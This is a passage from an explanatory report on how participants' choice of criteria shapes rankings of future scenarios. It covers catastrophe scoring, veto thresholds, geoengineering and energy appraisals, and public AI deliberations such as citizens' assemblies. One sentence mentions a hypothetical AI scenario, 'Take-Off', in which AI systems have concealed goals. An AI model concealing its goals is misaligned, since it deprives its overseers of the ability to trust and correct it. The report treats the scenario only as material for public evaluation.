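With a weight of 0.1 on catastrophe, fast growth ranks first despite scoring only 10 on that criterion. It would still rank first, by 72.5 to 69.1, if it scored 0, the worst possible, because its high scores for prosperity and health make up for the danger.

A veto threshold prevents this by removing any future that scores below a minimum on one criterion, much as Owen could do with a principle in Multicriteria Mapping. With a minimum of 20 for avoiding catastrophe, fast growth is removed and steady adoption ranks first.

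Giving catastrophe a very large weight would also keep fast growth from ranking first. But above a weight of 0.48, slow progress overtakes steady adoption, because its extra safety outweighs all its disadvantages. A veto removes the most dangerous future and lets people compare the other two as usual. It is therefore a more accurate way than a weight to express the view that some risks are unacceptable but a little safety is still worth trading for better health.

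The drawback of a veto is that a tiny difference in risk can rule out a future. On the scale that runs from a 10% chance to none, a minimum score of 20 means a chance of no more than 8%. A future with a chance of 8.1% is ruled out however good it is otherwise, while one with 7.9% stays in and may win. Nobody can estimate the danger of an AI future that precisely. The result also depends heavily on the minimum chosen. At 80, which allows a chance of up to 2%, steady adoption is ruled out too, and slow progress wins because it is the only future left.

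Outranking methods compare options in pairs and limit how far a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. The Government Analysis Function notes that they produce only an order, so an organiser could not tell how far ahead the first-placed option was.

A participant can veto a scenario only by setting a minimum score on a criterion she has listed. Nadia might well have ruled out fast growth if she had thought about catastrophe, but it is not on her list.

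### Scoring a small chance of a vast loss

The catastrophe scores so far depend on someone's choice of scale. The table shows four ways to convert the same three probabilities into scores and, for each, the weight at which steady adoption would overtake fast growth.

| How the chance becomes a score | Fast growth (9%) | Steady adoption (3%) | Slow progress (0.5%) | Reversal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
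| Score only the most likely outcome | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Equal steps from certain catastrophe (0) to none (100) | 91 | 97 | 99.5 | 0.66 |
| Equal steps from a 10% chance (0) to none (100) | 10 | 70 | 95 | 0.16 |
| 25 points for each tenfold cut, starting from certain catastrophe (0) | 26 | 38 | 58 | 0.49 |

The first method gives every future full marks, so adding catastrophe to the list of criteria doesn't change the ranking. Ram observes that many multi-criteria methods treat the consequences of each option as certain. A participant who scores a future as its author describes it does the same.

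The second and third methods are equivalent if people adjust their weights to the scale. The fourth is easier to use when chances range from one in ten to one in ten thousand, but it distorts how much the differences between them matter. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% adds 25 points, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.1%, although the first cut prevents ten times as many catastrophes on average.

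An analyst could instead multiply each scenario's score on the other criteria by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, because people must survive to benefit from prosperity. Fast growth, with a 91% chance, would keep 73.3 of its 80.5 points. Steady adoption, with a 97% chance, would keep 66.9 of its 69, so fast growth would rank first again. This method treats a catastrophe as a score of zero for prosperity, health and jobs. But a zero for prosperity may mean only the poorest economy the organiser had in mind, which would be far better than the end of civilisation.

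The most direct approach is to put the harm of a catastrophe in points. Steady adoption gives up 11.5 points on the listed criteria to cut the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points. That trade is worthwhile if a catastrophe is worse than a loss of 11.5 / 0.06, or about 190 points. Going from best to worst on prosperity, health and jobs together loses 100 points, so a catastrophe would have to be about twice as bad as that. If it is worse than a loss of about 940 points, even steady adoption is too risky and slow progress ranks first.

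Many people would consider the end of humanity far worse than either figure implies. If it counts as a loss of 10,000 points, each percentage point of risk lowers a future's score by as much as the whole range of the other criteria. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the estimated chances of catastrophe, which are the least certain numbers in the exercise. A participant who held this view and thought steady adoption was as dangerous as fast growth would rank fast growth higher.

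When a catastrophe is less likely, it takes a larger loss to reverse the ranking. If all three chances were a hundred times smaller, at 0.09%, 0.03% and 0.005%, a catastrophe would have to subtract about 19,000 points for steady adoption to rank above fast growth. Participants would then have to judge a tiny chance and an enormous loss, and they have little experience of either.

The Government Analysis Function warns that standard multi-criteria analysis does not reveal people's attitude to risk. For decisions with serious consequences, it suggests measuring that attitude by asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. An interviewer could offer Nadia a world worth 69 points for certain, or a gamble that usually leads to a world worth 80.5 points but sometimes to catastrophe. If the highest chance of catastrophe she would accept is one in a thousand, she is treating catastrophe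 as about 11,500 points worse than the better world. Given the chances in the table, her answer implies that she should rank slow progress first, which might surprise her. She could accept that ranking or revise her answer, and an organiser would learn more from her reasons than from the figure.

Ram proposes choosing between strategies by regret, which doesn't require probabilities. A strategy's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best available strategy there. Suppose light regulation of AI is worth 80.5 points if all goes well and 0 if there is a catastrophe, while strict regulation prevents the catastrophe and is worth 69 either way. The largest regret is 69 points for light regulation and 11.5 for strict regulation, so a government minimizing its largest regret would choose strict regulation. It would make the same choice even if the chance of catastrophe were one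 in a billion, which many people would consider too cautious.

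## What happened when other technology debates opened up their criteria

Nadia's example, in which adding one criterion changed the winner, is invented, but researchers have watched real people choose their own criteria in disputes over climate, energy, farming and medicine. The nearest precedents for judging AI scenarios are two of these projects, on hydrogen energy and on a small island, which asked participants to judge whole futures. The best comparison between participants' criteria and experts' criteria comes from geoengineering.

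### Twelve specialists on geoengineering

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a geoengineering proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Experts had rated it above other geoengineering proposals in earlier appraisals, which mostly considered effectiveness, feasibility and cost. Bellamy and colleagues argued that these appraisals were too narrow. Most treated geoengineering as an answer to a climate emergency or to slow progress on cutting emissions, and they hardly ever compared it with cutting emissions.

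In 2012, the researchers held Multicriteria Mapping interviews with 12 specialists chosen for variety. The group included a volcanologist, a charity manager and a government scientific adviser, and its members disagreed about research into geoengineering. Each scored seven core options for "responding to climate change". Three were geoengineering proposals: aerosol injection, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil. Three would cut emissions: voluntary low-carbon living, offshore wind and a new carbon market. The seventh was business as usual.

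The specialists wrote 61 criteria, about five each. The criteria covered the technical subjects of the earlier appraisals as well as the environment, politics, society and ethics. They included effects across borders, cultural acceptability, and ownership and control. The specialists also set 23 principles that an option had to meet to stay in the ranking. Fairness between generations appeared only as a principle.

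Most specialists ranked the options for cutting emissions above geoengineering. Business as usual nearly always came last, and aerosol injection did about as badly. Five specialists ruled out business as usual on principle, and four ruled out aerosol injection. The manager of an engineering institution ranked geoengineering above cutting emissions. The rankings were quite uncertain, since a low-ranked option that went well would often beat a high-ranked one that went badly.

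Some of the disagreement came from how people defined a criterion. Specialists who took "efficacy" to mean lower temperatures scored aerosol injection very high, while those who took it to mean less greenhouse gas scored it very low, because the particles don't remove carbon dioxide. Cost also depended on what people counted. Aerosol injection looked cheap to those who counted only the delivery of the particles, which one specialist put at around a billion dollars, and expensive to those who included compensation for regions that suffered side effects. If experts had written the list of criteria with a single definition of efficacy, readers might never have known that specialists disagreed about what it meant.

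The specialists could also add options, and seven of them proposed nine in total. Five of the nine came first in their proposer's own ranking. People often add an option because they like it, so organisers of AI exercises should expect the same. If Nadia could write a future, she would probably write one that did well on her criteria.

### Thirteen citizens on the same options

Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan (2014), in *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change*, describe a parallel appraisal by 13 residents of Norfolk, in eastern England. The researchers recruited them through an online survey that did not reveal the exact topic, and excluded people with environmental expertise. The citizens worked in a men's group and a women's group, which agreed on a common set of criteria. Several weeks later, they questioned specialists at a workshop and scored the options the same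 day. Only two of the 12 specialists could attend, and one citizen missed the scoring because of illness.

The citizens produced 32 criteria under seven headings. Unlike the specialists, they had a heading for safety but none for politics or co-benefits (useful side effects). Each group covered the other's subjects under its own headings, though, so the two lists differ less than they appear to.

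Both sides ranked voluntary low-carbon living and offshore wind as the top two options, and aerosol injection and business as usual as the bottom two. The men on the citizens' panel ranked aerosol injection above air capture, partly because they worried about the cost of air capture, while the women ranked air capture higher. The women also marked the carbon market down heavily. Bellamy and colleagues think some of them had misunderstood it, because their discussion turned to possible wars over carbon credits. Participants who choose their own criteria can still misunderstand the options they are scoring, and AI futures are much harder to describe than a carbon market.

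Citizens and specialists agreed to a striking degree, but their appraisals were not independent. The same researchers chose the core options, wrote the descriptions, sorted the criteria into groups, and spoke for the ten specialists who missed the workshop. It would be stronger evidence that the ranking reflects the options themselves if separate teams had written their own descriptions and their results agreed.

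### How much of the change came from the criteria

Some of aerosol injection's fall in the rankings had nothing to do with criteria. Besides adding criteria, the researchers widened the set of options, changed the framing from emergencies to climate change in general, and brought in new people. Earlier appraisals that left out offshore wind, for example, could not have ranked aerosol injection below it.

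The relative ranking of the geoengineering proposals is more informative. If people's scores stay the same, adding offshore wind to the list cannot change whether biochar ranks above aerosol injection. The table compares biochar and aerosol injection, using the broad grades that the researchers gave to each group's scores. The first three rows cover the technical subjects that earlier appraisals focused on.

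| Heading | Biochar (citizens) | Aerosol injection (citizens) | Biochar (specialists) | Aerosol injection (specialists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Moderate | High | Poor | Poor or very poor |
| Feasibility | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Poor |
| Economics | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Environment | Moderate | Very poor | High | Very poor |
| Society | Moderate | Poor | High | Very poor |
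| Ethics | Moderate | Poor | Moderate | Very poor |
| Safety | High | Poor | No heading | No heading |
| Politics | No heading | No heading | High | Very poor |

The citizens rated aerosol injection higher than biochar for efficacy and about the same for feasibility and economics. Judging by these grades, aerosol injection would have beaten biochar if these technical criteria had been the only ones. But biochar did better on all four of the other criteria, and it finished ahead overall in both the men's and the women's group. This seems to be a real reversal of the ranking, because the same people scored the same two options. Neither the wider set of options nor the new framing can explain why the technical criteria gave a different result from the full list.

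The specialists, however, already rated biochar at least as highly as aerosol injection on the technical criteria, so the extra criteria only widened its lead. Something else must explain why these specialists were less impressed by aerosol injection than earlier experts had been. Many of them thought it would be hard to carry out, and several defined efficacy as removing greenhouse gases.

This comparison is limited because a grade of "moderate" covers a range of scores, so one option may have been slightly ahead where the table shows a tie. People who had only three headings might also have used them differently. For example, a citizen worried about the world's weather might have given aerosol injection a lower score for feasibility if no heading covered the environment.

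### What happened to the extreme risks

Aerosol injection carries an unusual danger called the termination problem. If the injections stopped, the warming that the particles had been masking would arrive suddenly. Specialists raised this problem, and one worried that some environmental damage would be irreversible, while another feared that parts of the Earth system might tip into a different state. None of these dangers appears as a criterion or principle in Bellamy and colleagues' published list. That list sorts the specialists' 61 criteria into 26 subgroups, so a more specific criterion could have disappeared in the sorting.

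Some specialists raised the termination problem when they scored the environment. Others raised it under economics, because a world that depended on the particles would have to keep paying for them. A broad criterion can take in an extreme risk if the person scoring knows about it. But the risk then has no weight of its own. Under the environment, it shared a score with damage to the ozone layer and changes to the monsoon.

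The citizens came across the same problem when they considered efficacy. One pointed out that the injections would have to continue to avoid going "back to square one". The concern there was wasted effort, whereas the specialists worried that a sudden jump in temperature would itself do harm. The citizens still gave aerosol injection good scores for efficacy.

The end of the world came up when the citizens' panel scored business as usual for safety. One woman expected humanity to be around for a long time. Another would have liked to agree, but said she had seen "too many world ending films lately". Citizens thinking of the near future were less concerned about safety than those thinking further ahead, so whether the criterion covered the worst outcomes could depend on the period each person had in mind. Organisers of AI exercises could avoid this by stating the period.

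### Seven energy futures

Geoengineering proposals are actions a government could take. A future is harder to judge because it combines many technologies and policies that people may like or dislike separately. *Scenarios and futures in the governance of sustainable innovation pathways* (McDowall, 2017) includes McDowall's work with Malcolm Eames on which hydrogen future would be most sustainable for Britain. The few earlier appraisals typically used a short list of criteria, such as carbon emissions, cost and air pollutants.

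About 40 experts and stakeholders helped develop the hydrogen futures at a workshop in 2004. The researchers then described six ways Britain might make and use hydrogen around 2040 to 2050. Fifteen people scored these futures and the existing energy system in Multicriteria Mapping interviews. The interviewees included an environmental campaigner, a climate scientist, civil servants, and people from the nuclear, oil and car industries.

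| Future | Main features | How it ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity store | Renewable electricity makes hydrogen where people need it | Best overall; first or joint first for seven people |
| Ubiquitous hydrogen | A hydrogen grid serves most buildings | Joint first for two people and possibly first for two more |
| Synthetic liquid fuel | Factories turn renewable hydrogen into a liquid such as methanol | First for nobody, but did well for six people if things went well |
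| Central pipeline | Large nuclear, fossil-fuel and renewable plants supply a pipeline | Widest spread; first for one person, last for two, ruled out by one |
| Liquid hydrogen | Nuclear and renewable plants supply an international market | First for nobody; last for three people, ruled out by one |
| Forecourt reforming | Filling stations make hydrogen from natural gas | Worst of the six hydrogen futures; last for six people |
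| Status quo | Oil, natural gas and today's electricity grid | First for nobody and often last |

The participants agreed more about what to avoid than about what to pursue. Nobody ranked forecourt reforming or the status quo first, but one person ranked the central pipeline first while another ruled it out. Much of the disagreement was about nuclear power and local control of energy. Three participants strongly opposed nuclear power and favoured local, renewable systems. Another six cared mainly about economic feasibility and doubted that the choice of technology would change society much. McDowall concludes that even people with perfect foresight might not agree on the most sustainable future, because they want different kinds of society.

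The researchers gave participants five headings (environmental, economic, social, energy security and other) and let them write the criteria under each. The 15 participants produced 98 criteria, many of them similar. The headings may have reminded people of subjects they would otherwise have missed, but four participants still listed nothing under the social heading, and seven listed only whether the public would accept the technology. They mostly treated public acceptance as an obstacle to building the system rather than as something valuable in itself.

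Several participants also made feasibility a criterion, which mixes up how good a future would be with how likely it is. One future, Electricity store, lost points because some people doubted that Britain could build enough renewable power. An AI exercise could have the same problem if a participant gave a future with strong human control a low score because he didn't believe governments would manage it. Organisers could ask about feasibility separately.

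How the researchers combined technologies into futures also influenced the ranking. The campaigner ruled out the central pipeline and liquid hydrogen futures because both included nuclear power. The nuclear expert thought the electricity store future would be more robust if it included nuclear power. McDowall accepts that different combinations might have produced a rather different ranking. AI scenarios have the same problem. Take-Off combines strong growth with AI systems that have concealed goals, so a low total score doesn't show which of these a participant objected to. The participant's scores on separate criteria would help, and so would a variant of Take-Off without the concealed goals.

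Only one of the 15, an energy policy researcher, listed "catastrophic risk" as a criterion. A sustainable energy consultant said that moving closer to catastrophic climate change was probably worse than leaving nuclear waste to later generations, but did not list catastrophe as a criterion. The consultant's closest criterion was cost-effective cuts in carbon emissions, which may have been an adequate substitute because the danger the consultant had in mind came from carbon. AI has no single, well-measured quantity that could stand in for its dangers.

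At the end of each interview, the researchers presented two short "sideswipe" scenarios, one with rapid climate change and the other with a lasting oil and gas crisis. The participants were specialists in the field, and many found the scenarios plausible and not very different from what they already expected. Yet they had not allowed for such conditions when they scored the hydrogen futures. Most thought the sideswipes would change the weights they gave to carbon emissions and energy security, but there was no time to redo the appraisal, so nobody knows whether the rankings would have changed.

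### A small island

Benedicto Royuela, Eames and Buckingham (2016), in "Participative foresight scenario mapping", adapted Multicriteria Mapping to the long-term future of Flores, an island in the Azores. They developed two scenarios, first with specialised stakeholders and decision-makers and then with lay citizens. Residents therefore helped write the scenarios, which the public did not do in the hydrogen project or for the British government's AI scenarios.

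The researchers concluded that the method helped identify preferred futures, though participants were very uncertain about both scenarios. They also found that expert knowledge was of limited use for judging scenarios that cover so many subjects, and they questioned the usual division between experts and laypeople. This probably applies to AI too. An AI engineer may be an expert on whether the systems in Take-Off would obey people and still be a layperson on how mass unemployment would affect family life.

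*Identity and decision-making for sustainability in the context of small islands* (Benedicto, 2014), another article from the project, reports that islanders preferred greener development but had low expectations of change. Participants also kept bringing up their sense of identity, which became a theme of the project even though the researcher had not planned to study it. A questionnaire with a fixed list of criteria might not have let them raise it.

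Flores is an easier case than AI because its residents know the island and can picture what more tourism or greener farming would do to it.

### Crops, kidneys and carbon removal

Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, carried out an early test of Multicriteria Mapping during the British controversy over genetically modified food. They compared ways of growing oilseed rape, with and without genetic modification, from various perspectives in the debate. They objected that official appraisals routinely excluded cultural and social aspects of risk. They credit their pilot study with only "modest insights" for policy. Bellamy and colleagues noted that their own study and this one both produced wide ranges between optimistic and pessimistic scores.

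In the Deliberative Mapping project on the shortage of donor kidneys, transplants from animals ranked low. Sending radioactive waste into space also ranked low in a later project that used the same method. Bellamy and colleagues see a parallel with the low ranking of aerosol injection, which people also regarded as a high-risk technology.

Participants may have judged these options correctly, but an open list of criteria may also let them count one doubt several times. The geoengineering specialists had separate criteria for the state of knowledge, technical feasibility, political acceptability and social acceptability, so someone who distrusts an untested technology could mark it down on all four. Participants judging AI scenarios could penalise unfamiliar futures in the same way. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results, though, since business as usual did badly in the climate study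 and the status quo did badly in the hydrogen one.

These projects involved few people, but Bellamy (2022), in *Mapping public appraisals of carbon dioxide removal*, developed a multi-criteria survey of 2,111 people representative of the British public. They judged five ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air, plus the option of not removing it. They rated habitat restoration highest, followed by planting forests, building with wood, burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon, and finally capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air. Methods that people often describe as natural did better than technological ones. The Norfolk citizens had also discussed geoengineering in terms of what was natural, without prompting from the researchers.

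The published summary of the survey does not show whether respondents wrote their own criteria, chose them from a list or used a fixed set, so its results can't be attributed to free choice. If each respondent had written five criteria, the average among the geoengineering specialists, analysts would have had to sort more than 10,000 entries.

### What small, hand-picked groups can show

The researchers in the geoengineering and hydrogen studies chose specialists for their differences rather than to represent a population. This is a good way to find out which criteria exist and why people disagree. A single campaigner who rules out nuclear power shows that the objection exists, and her reasons can be worth hearing even if few people share them.

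Groups this small are a poor guide to how common a view is, and they can miss some views entirely. Even a random sample of 12 people would have a 28% chance of missing a view that one person in ten holds. Choosing people for their variety can reduce that chance, but only for differences the organisers think of in advance. One of the 15 hydrogen participants listed catastrophic risk. If the 15 had been a random sample of energy specialists, the true share who would list it could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 32%.

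The effect of the criteria is even harder to measure. None of these researchers report randomly assigning people to write their own criteria or use a fixed list. In the geoengineering work, the closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the technical rows and the full list, which anyone could repeat with the original scores and weights. It shows how a ranking changes when criteria are removed, but not how people would have scored the options if they had started with the short list.

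An experiment could answer that question by giving two groups the same futures, descriptions and time, and changing only who chose the criteria. It would have to be much larger than these studies. If 50% of people given a fixed list ranked a particular AI future first, compared with 70% of those who wrote their own criteria, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

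## What people have used to judge AI futures

Researchers most often write scenarios about new technology to find out what people need and value. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 papers and classed 22 as having this main purpose, including 12 about AI. Another 12 papers were meant to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures with technology. Ten were meant to provoke ethical reflection, ten to anticipate threats, and five to explore reactions to new devices such as a contraceptive microchip.

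The papers about values tended to give participants the least freedom. On the four-level scale of participation, 21 of the 59 papers only consulted people, for example by asking them to rank options. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of those 21. In 13 papers participants could change what the researchers had written, and in 17 they helped to create it. Only five papers gave participants authority over the outcome, and the other three involved only their authors.

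For one of the five, members of ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked around their area together and discussed which technologies would help them. People on such a walk can bring up anything they care about, but they end up listing what they want without judging several futures.

### Harms and benefits in people's own words

In *Particip-AI*, an early survey, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let 295 people in the United States name harms and benefits themselves, though for single uses of AI. They aimed for equal numbers from ten groups of different ethnicity and age, so the sample was varied but not representative.

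Participants first read about "Tech-X", which resembled the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10", an imagined successor five to ten years later with expert-level knowledge. They listed tasks for each and picked the one that AI would change most. They described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harms of misuse, and the harms if it worked badly. They then described the harms and benefits of never developing this application. Finally, they said whether developers should go ahead, and 83% said yes. Much of the description of Tech-X 10 already fits AI systems in 2026, so the answers are more useful as a record of what people care about than as expectations of a distant future.

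The researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers into themes and had GPT-4 sort the rest. The table shows how many people named each main kind of harm. The figures in brackets are those people's average ratings, on an eight-point scale, of how bad the harms would be.

| Kind of harm | From misuse | From poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological, such as manipulation | 35.3% (5.8) | 26.4% (5.3) |
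| Economic | 32.5% (5.4) | 33.6% (4.6) |
| Safety and security | 21.7% (6.3) | 7.8% (6.1) |
| Physical | 16.9% (6.7) | 29.8% (6.3) |
| Unreliable AI | 15.9% (5.2) | 24.1% (5.4) |
| Less learning and personal development | 12.9% (4.4) | 12.5% (4.4) |
| Less reliable institutions and society | 12.2% (5.7) | 9.2% (5.5) |
| Slower progress | 2.0% (7.5) | 4.7% (6.6) |

The harms that people named most often were not the ones they rated worst. Twice as many people named economic harm from misuse as named physical harm, but those who named physical harm gave higher ratings. An analyst who weighted harms by number of mentions would therefore give too much weight to economic harm relative to physical harm. The ratings are also only a rough guide to weights, because each one covered everything a person had written about misuse or poor performance.

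Extinction, which the researchers counted under safety and security, came up in 5.8% of the answers about misuse (about 17 people) and 2.0% of those about poor performance (about 6 people). These figures are a poor estimate of how many people would mention extinction when judging a whole future, because each person was thinking about one task they had chosen, and someone thinking about meal planning has little reason to mention extinction.

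Participants also named some harms that are less prominent on experts' lists, such as distrust of institutions. Experts more often discuss environmental damage and the treatment of workers who prepare training data. Fewer than 2% of the answers about either kind of harm mentioned the environment.

The harm people saw when asked about going without the application predicted their final decision better than the harms and benefits of having it. Some wrote, for example, that patients would go on suffering from treatable illnesses. People think of criteria like this when they imagine the alternative, so an organiser who shows them a single AI future and asks what is wrong with it could easily miss such criteria.

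Participants cited human potential on both sides of that comparison, so two people could share this criterion and still give the same future opposite scores. About a third (32.9%) thought that going without the application would hold people back, mostly by wasting their time or slowing their personal growth. More (43.4%) thought that going without it would help people grow, since they would depend less on technology and learn more for themselves.

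### Stories with a verdict built in

Participants can also write the scenarios. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich and colleagues asked people to write a story about generative AI in the news, drawing on their personal or professional experience. They then asked whether a legal duty to disclose AI use would change the story.

Writers can include any value they like in such stories, but they don't have to say which matter most. Suppose someone writes about a journalist who loses her job to a chatbot, which then publishes a false report that ruins a local politician. The writer may care most about employment, truth or fair elections. An analyst who wants criteria has to infer them from the plot or ask the writer.

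*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used a language model to write its stories. The researchers prompted it for stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, that showed the negative effects of AI in the media without resolving them. They also specified the type of harm each story should be about. This is sensible for a study of how regulation might reduce harm, but readers can do little more than judge how bad the harm is, because the stories give them no benefits to weigh against it.

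*On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes a workshop at the Berlin research cluster SCRIPTS where three groups of five people had an hour to write a scenario for the next ten years. The organisers decided in advance that one scenario would be a dystopia, one a utopia and one ambivalent, but let the groups choose the content. Hermann's group, which was assigned the utopia, wanted fair and efficient healthcare, more discussion in schools, easier dealings with public offices, digital sovereignty, and a ban on business models whose algorithms divide society. The group then described a day in the life of a teenager called Kai, with AI mostly in the background.

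This list shows what five people hoped for, but not whether they worried about disasters, since they were asked to imagine a future without them. One participant told Hermann that he had never thought so positively about the future before the exercise.

### Four futures for democracy

Scenario texts can limit the criteria people use, even when nobody gives them a list. One example is the University of Vaasa's *Values in Motion* session at a Finnish festival in 2026, where the audience voted on which future for democracy was most likely and discussed which values should shape AI. In the four scenarios, AI strengthened today's democracy, transformed it into something radically new, weakened and narrowed it, or made it collapse. The scenario descriptions covered participation, manipulated information, unequal access to AI, and trust.

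Suppose Nadia had gone to the session and chosen "health" as a criterion. None of the four descriptions mentions health, so she would have to guess how healthy people would be in each future or give all four the same score, which would leave her ranking unchanged. The criterion "Citizens have a say" would separate the futures clearly. She could choose any criterion she liked, but only some would distinguish the futures as described.

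The wording also determines much of the ranking, since hardly anyone who values democracy would prefer its collapse to its improvement. The main open question is whether a stronger version of today's democracy would be better than a radically new one, and few in the audience thought the new one would come about.

The rest of the session suggests that the subject strongly influences which values people mention. When discussing public administration, the audience worried about depending on foreign technology companies and about AI models whose values might conflict with those of Finnish society. When discussing care, people worried that patients who refused electronic monitoring might get worse treatment. The organisers probably influenced this too by asking, for example, whether people would agree to implant a monitoring chip in their child. They have not published a count of the values people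 named, so the session doesn't show how large the effect is.

An organiser who wants participants to choose their criteria freely could describe every future under the same broad range of headings, including some unrelated to that future's main theme. Participants could also ask for missing details before they score anything, but the organiser would have to invent many of the answers, which could easily bias the result.

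### A county writes rules for itself

Citizens' assemblies give randomly selected people time to learn about a subject and agree on proposals. In spring 2026 one met over three weekends in Snohomish County, near Seattle. The organisers sent 15,000 invitations, and 40 residents began work in May, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The local radio station KNKX gives the number of participants as 29 in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

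The lead organiser, Jillian Youngblood, said of the members, "They start with a blank page", in The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), although two county councillors had already suggested the subject, which was the county's own use of AI. The National Civic League's announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, also included two criteria in its description of the task, which was to consider how AI could make services "more effective and efficient".

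Members easily added other criteria about county services. They wanted staff to disclose AI-written emails, people to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaked. Environmental criteria were harder to add. Jessica Rhodes, a member, told KNKX that facilitators were dismissive of environmental concerns and kept steering the group back on topic. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix.

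Youngblood replied that the facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. That is fair for a meeting about county policy, but the organisers had included a role-play about a dispute over data centres, so members could reasonably think the subject was relevant. An organiser who treats a concern as off topic also rules it out as a criterion.

The voting rule also removed some values. Proposals needed 80% support to pass, and one saying that the county should use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79%. If 29 people voted, 23 were in favour, one fewer than needed. The final report still includes it among several dozen proposals with "broad support", but someone who read only the 35 that passed could wrongly conclude that members cared little about jobs.

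### Choosing the issues in Switzerland

In November 2025, an assembly of 40 residents in French-speaking Switzerland met for four days to discuss a much broader subject, AI in society as a whole. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they heard from experts and politicians, formed eight clusters of issues, then chose and merged these until they had five. They wrote two objectives for each issue and 20 proposals in total.

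The organisers had earlier surveyed 734 people and drawn all 40 members from them. This allows an unusual comparison between a fixed list of problems and the issues people chose after discussion.

| Problem on the survey's list | Very or extremely concerned | Place in the assembly's results |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% | An objective to fight cybercrime |
| Difficulty telling real information from AI-generated content | 77% | An issue on tracing where content comes from |
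| Loss of privacy | 65% | Part of an issue on responsible practices |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | In the preamble, but not an issue or objective |
| Job losses | 59% | An issue on the world of work |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | Not named in any issue or objective |

The members also cared about things that were not among the survey's six prepared problems. They called for more sport, theatre and other social activities so that people would not "fall into an 'all-AI' world", and they wanted stronger copyright. An organiser who used only the prepared problems would have had no category for human company.

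On loss of control, by contrast, none of the 20 proposals is specifically about limiting AI's power to make decisions by itself, although members asked for such limits in the preamble and called AI a "good servant, bad master". A proposed audit body or federal AI office might deal with them. In the survey, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI had received 21.3% of the choices for Switzerland's policy priorities, almost as many as ethics and transparency.

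Every member had answered the survey, which asked about uncontrollable AI, so forgetting is not an obvious explanation. They may have thought other issues were more urgent, or that Switzerland could do little about this one. They also had to produce proposals, and it is easier to propose a label for human-made art than a way to keep control of a very capable machine. The concern could also have dropped out when eight clusters became five.

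The comparison is limited because only about 10% of those invited answered the survey, and the 40 members may have been less worried about control than the other respondents. Still, the assembly suggests that a group's final list of issues may not include all its criteria. Members can value something and still leave it out because they have no proposal to make about it.

### Six countries, three topics at a time

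The Global AI Dialogues asked people more directly about desirable futures. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, reports on one-day events in 2024 with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. Each small group was concerned with either generative AI or technology that processes images of faces. The group chose one of three prepared topics, such as policing, and discussed what would happen if the technology became established in that area. Members voted on which consequences mattered most, described a desirable future and worked backwards to the steps that could lead to it.

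The organisers also handed out cards listing risks from the academic literature, which partly prompted the groups' concerns. The table compares the resulting values with those from the two assemblies.

| Exercise | What the organisers supplied | Values in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County | The subject of AI in county services; expert talks | Transparency, accountability, privacy, human oversight, environment |
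| French-speaking Switzerland | The subject of AI in society; a survey; expert talks | Human rights, equal access, human company, dignity for people who lose work, authenticity, data protection |
| Global dialogues on generative AI | Education, public services or the arts; risk cards | Accessibility, education, safety and robustness, privacy, environment |
| Global dialogues on face technology | Policing, corporate surveillance or social life; risk cards | Public safety, convenience, accuracy, fairness, privacy, free expression, self-determination, environment |

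Privacy or data protection appears in every row. This may be because people widely value it, or because all four exercises concerned everyday technology, where personal data is an obvious subject. Talks, surveys and cards had also introduced many of these values beforehand, so the table can't show what people would have named unprompted.

When people cared about human control, they mostly meant control over everyday decisions. Snohomish residents wanted a person to make the final decision about a public service, which is different from wanting humanity to stay in charge of AI.

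In the dialogues, 96% to 100% of those who had discussed generative AI, depending on the country, said it could be part of a desirable future if it met certain conditions, and 75% to 100% said the same of face technology. Some of these conditions may work like the principles in Multicriteria Mapping, which rule out any future that fails them, while others might be traded for greater convenience. An organiser would have to ask participants which are which before adding up any scores.

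Other recent exercises have narrower subjects. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Arcanjo and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in which members of the public and other stakeholders imagined future AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people, and built simple models of them. The researchers found it hard to turn such speculative ideas into systems engineers could build. In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day event in Edinburgh, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists proposals on skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight.

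Some organisers choose the values themselves. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes public forums by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in North America and India. Participants discuss AI agents in terms of three "pillars": transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. They can say how much transparency they expect, but someone mainly worried about unemployment has to connect that worry to one of the pillars.

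### Principles for a chatbot

People have had more say over criteria when the subject was how an AI system should behave. The best-known example is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles, which its own staff had drafted. The two organisations invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on possible principles and add their own.

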